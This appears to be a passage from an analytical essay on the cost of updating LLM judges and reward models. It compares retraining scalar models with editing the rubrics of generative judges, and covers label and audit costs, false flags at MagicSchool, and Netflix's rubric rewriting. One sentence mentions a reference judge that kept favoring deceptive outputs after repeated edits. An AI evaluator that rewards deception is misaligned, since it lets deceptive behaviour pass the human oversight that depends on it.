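This example assumes four updates a year and raters who cost $50 an hour, close to the pay that Báo Gia Lai reports for the OpenAI work. A judgment with written reasons takes 12 minutes, so it costs $10. For each domain, every update needs 1,000 new labels, each from one rater, and an audit of 300 answers by three raters, as at Netflix. Retraining takes 1,500 GPU-hours and the test run takes 7,680, in line with the figures in the last section. The assumed price is $2 per GPU-hour.

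| Domains | Labels | Audits | Retraining | Test run | One update | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $15,360 | $37,360 | $149,440 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $45,000 | $3,000 | $15,360 | $113,360 | $453,440 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $3,000 | $15,360 | $208,360 | $833,440 |

Human work makes up about half of the bill with one domain and 91% with ten, because labels and audits grow with the number of domains while this estimate assumes computing costs stay the same. Retraining would take longer with more data, but even ten times as much retraining would add only $27,000 to an update. Specialists cost far more than general raters. If clinicians charge $200 an hour, labels and audits for a medical domain come to $76,000 per update instead of $19,000.

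Synthetic labels would cut this cost roughly in half. Huang, Qiu and Sala's figures imply a price of 1.8 cents per label for GPT-4, so 10,000 labels would cost $180. An update for ten domains would then cost about $108,500, with audits accounting for 83% of it. Smaller audits would save money but miss more errors. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, a sample of 300 answers measures this to within about 4.5 points either way, while a sample of 75 measures it only to within 9. When no person has checked the training labels, only the audit would reveal errors in them.

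The estimate assumes that every domain needs new labels each time. If only one of the ten has changed, the labels cost $10,000. But retraining can alter the judge's behaviour in any domain, so a careful developer would still audit all ten, and the update would cost $118,360 in total.

### Editing the judge instead of retraining it

The best argument for generative judges is that many updates require no new labels. An LLM judge can take its standard from a prompt, so a company that decides its assistant should flatter users less can add a sentence to the rubric the same day. A scalar model stores its standard in its weights, and changing that standard requires collecting labels that reflect the new one.

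In the example above, suppose each of the ten domains has its own rubric and only one rubric changes. The weights and the other nine prompts stay the same, so the judge should behave as before in those nine domains. The developer needs one audit and a test run, which cost $24,360 instead of $118,360. The $94,000 saved would pay for hosting the judge in about 12 policy runs at the same GPU price. On these assumptions, cheaper upkeep could easily make up for the extra computation that a generative judge needs.

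*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. It used 21 LLM judges to detect unsafe or unhelpful messages, but only 0.6% of their flags pointed to real failures. The team softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge, and ran each judge several times, raising a flag only if every run found a failure. Confirmed false flags fell by 99%, and the share of flags that were real rose to 49%.

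Requiring every run to agree could also hide real failures. A judge that catches a failure 90% of the time would catch it in all three runs only 73% of the time, if the runs were independent. Russell reports that the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, and that 8 of the 21 had improved on that set. This is reassuring about the worst messages but less informative about subtle failures, where repeated runs are more likely to disagree.

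A single generative judge may also replace several scalar models. Meta had to retrain separate models for helpfulness and safety, whereas Netflix fills the same prompt template with a different rubric for each criterion. Netflix also uses the judge both to block bad explanations and to guide revisions, which Kong and colleagues say reduces the cost of aligning the judge with people.

Finally, a judge that is just a prompt can switch to a better model as soon as one comes out. This probably helps most in logic and code, and the Arena comparisons showed little gain. If the judge lacks information about what people prefer, a more capable model may not solve the problem.

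Changing a rubric does not necessarily improve it. Netflix had a language model rewrite each rubric after seeing the judge's mistakes. For one of the three criteria, rewriting based only on wrong verdicts made the judge worse at catching bad explanations in every round, and the team ended up with essentially the original text. Rewriting worked once the model also saw cases where the judge and the human rater had rejected an explanation for different reasons. The gain depended on a set of about 900 labelled explanations for which raters had written down their reasons. According to sysdesign-wiki, automatic prompt optimisation for the synopsis judge used about 300 samples per criterion, and people then refined the results by hand. Editing a rubric avoids the need for new training labels only if the developer already has good labels to test the edit on.

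Some faults also persist after repeated edits, as the reference judge's tendency to favor deceptive outputs did. A rubric can't supply missing knowledge either. If a judge can't find the error in a graduate-level chemistry answer, a prompt that asks for accuracy won't help.

The argument is weakest for models trained specifically to judge, which include all generative reward models in the strict sense. Training on thousands of labels can leave a judge with tendencies that one new sentence in the prompt doesn't override. Even without this training, such a sentence may have little effect on a judge, as Pitis and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B Instruct. To benefit from a new base model, the developer of a trained judge also has to repeat the training on that model. But trained judges are often the practical choice for policy training, because small models tend to judge poorly without fine-tuning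 and calling a much larger one for every answer is expensive.

When the underlying model changes, the two kinds of judge cost nearly the same to update. In the ten-domain example, the old labels stay valid, so a developer with a trained judge pays $108,360 for audits, retraining and a test run. A developer with a prompted judge avoids the $3,000 for retraining but still has to audit all ten domains, because a different model may apply every rubric differently.
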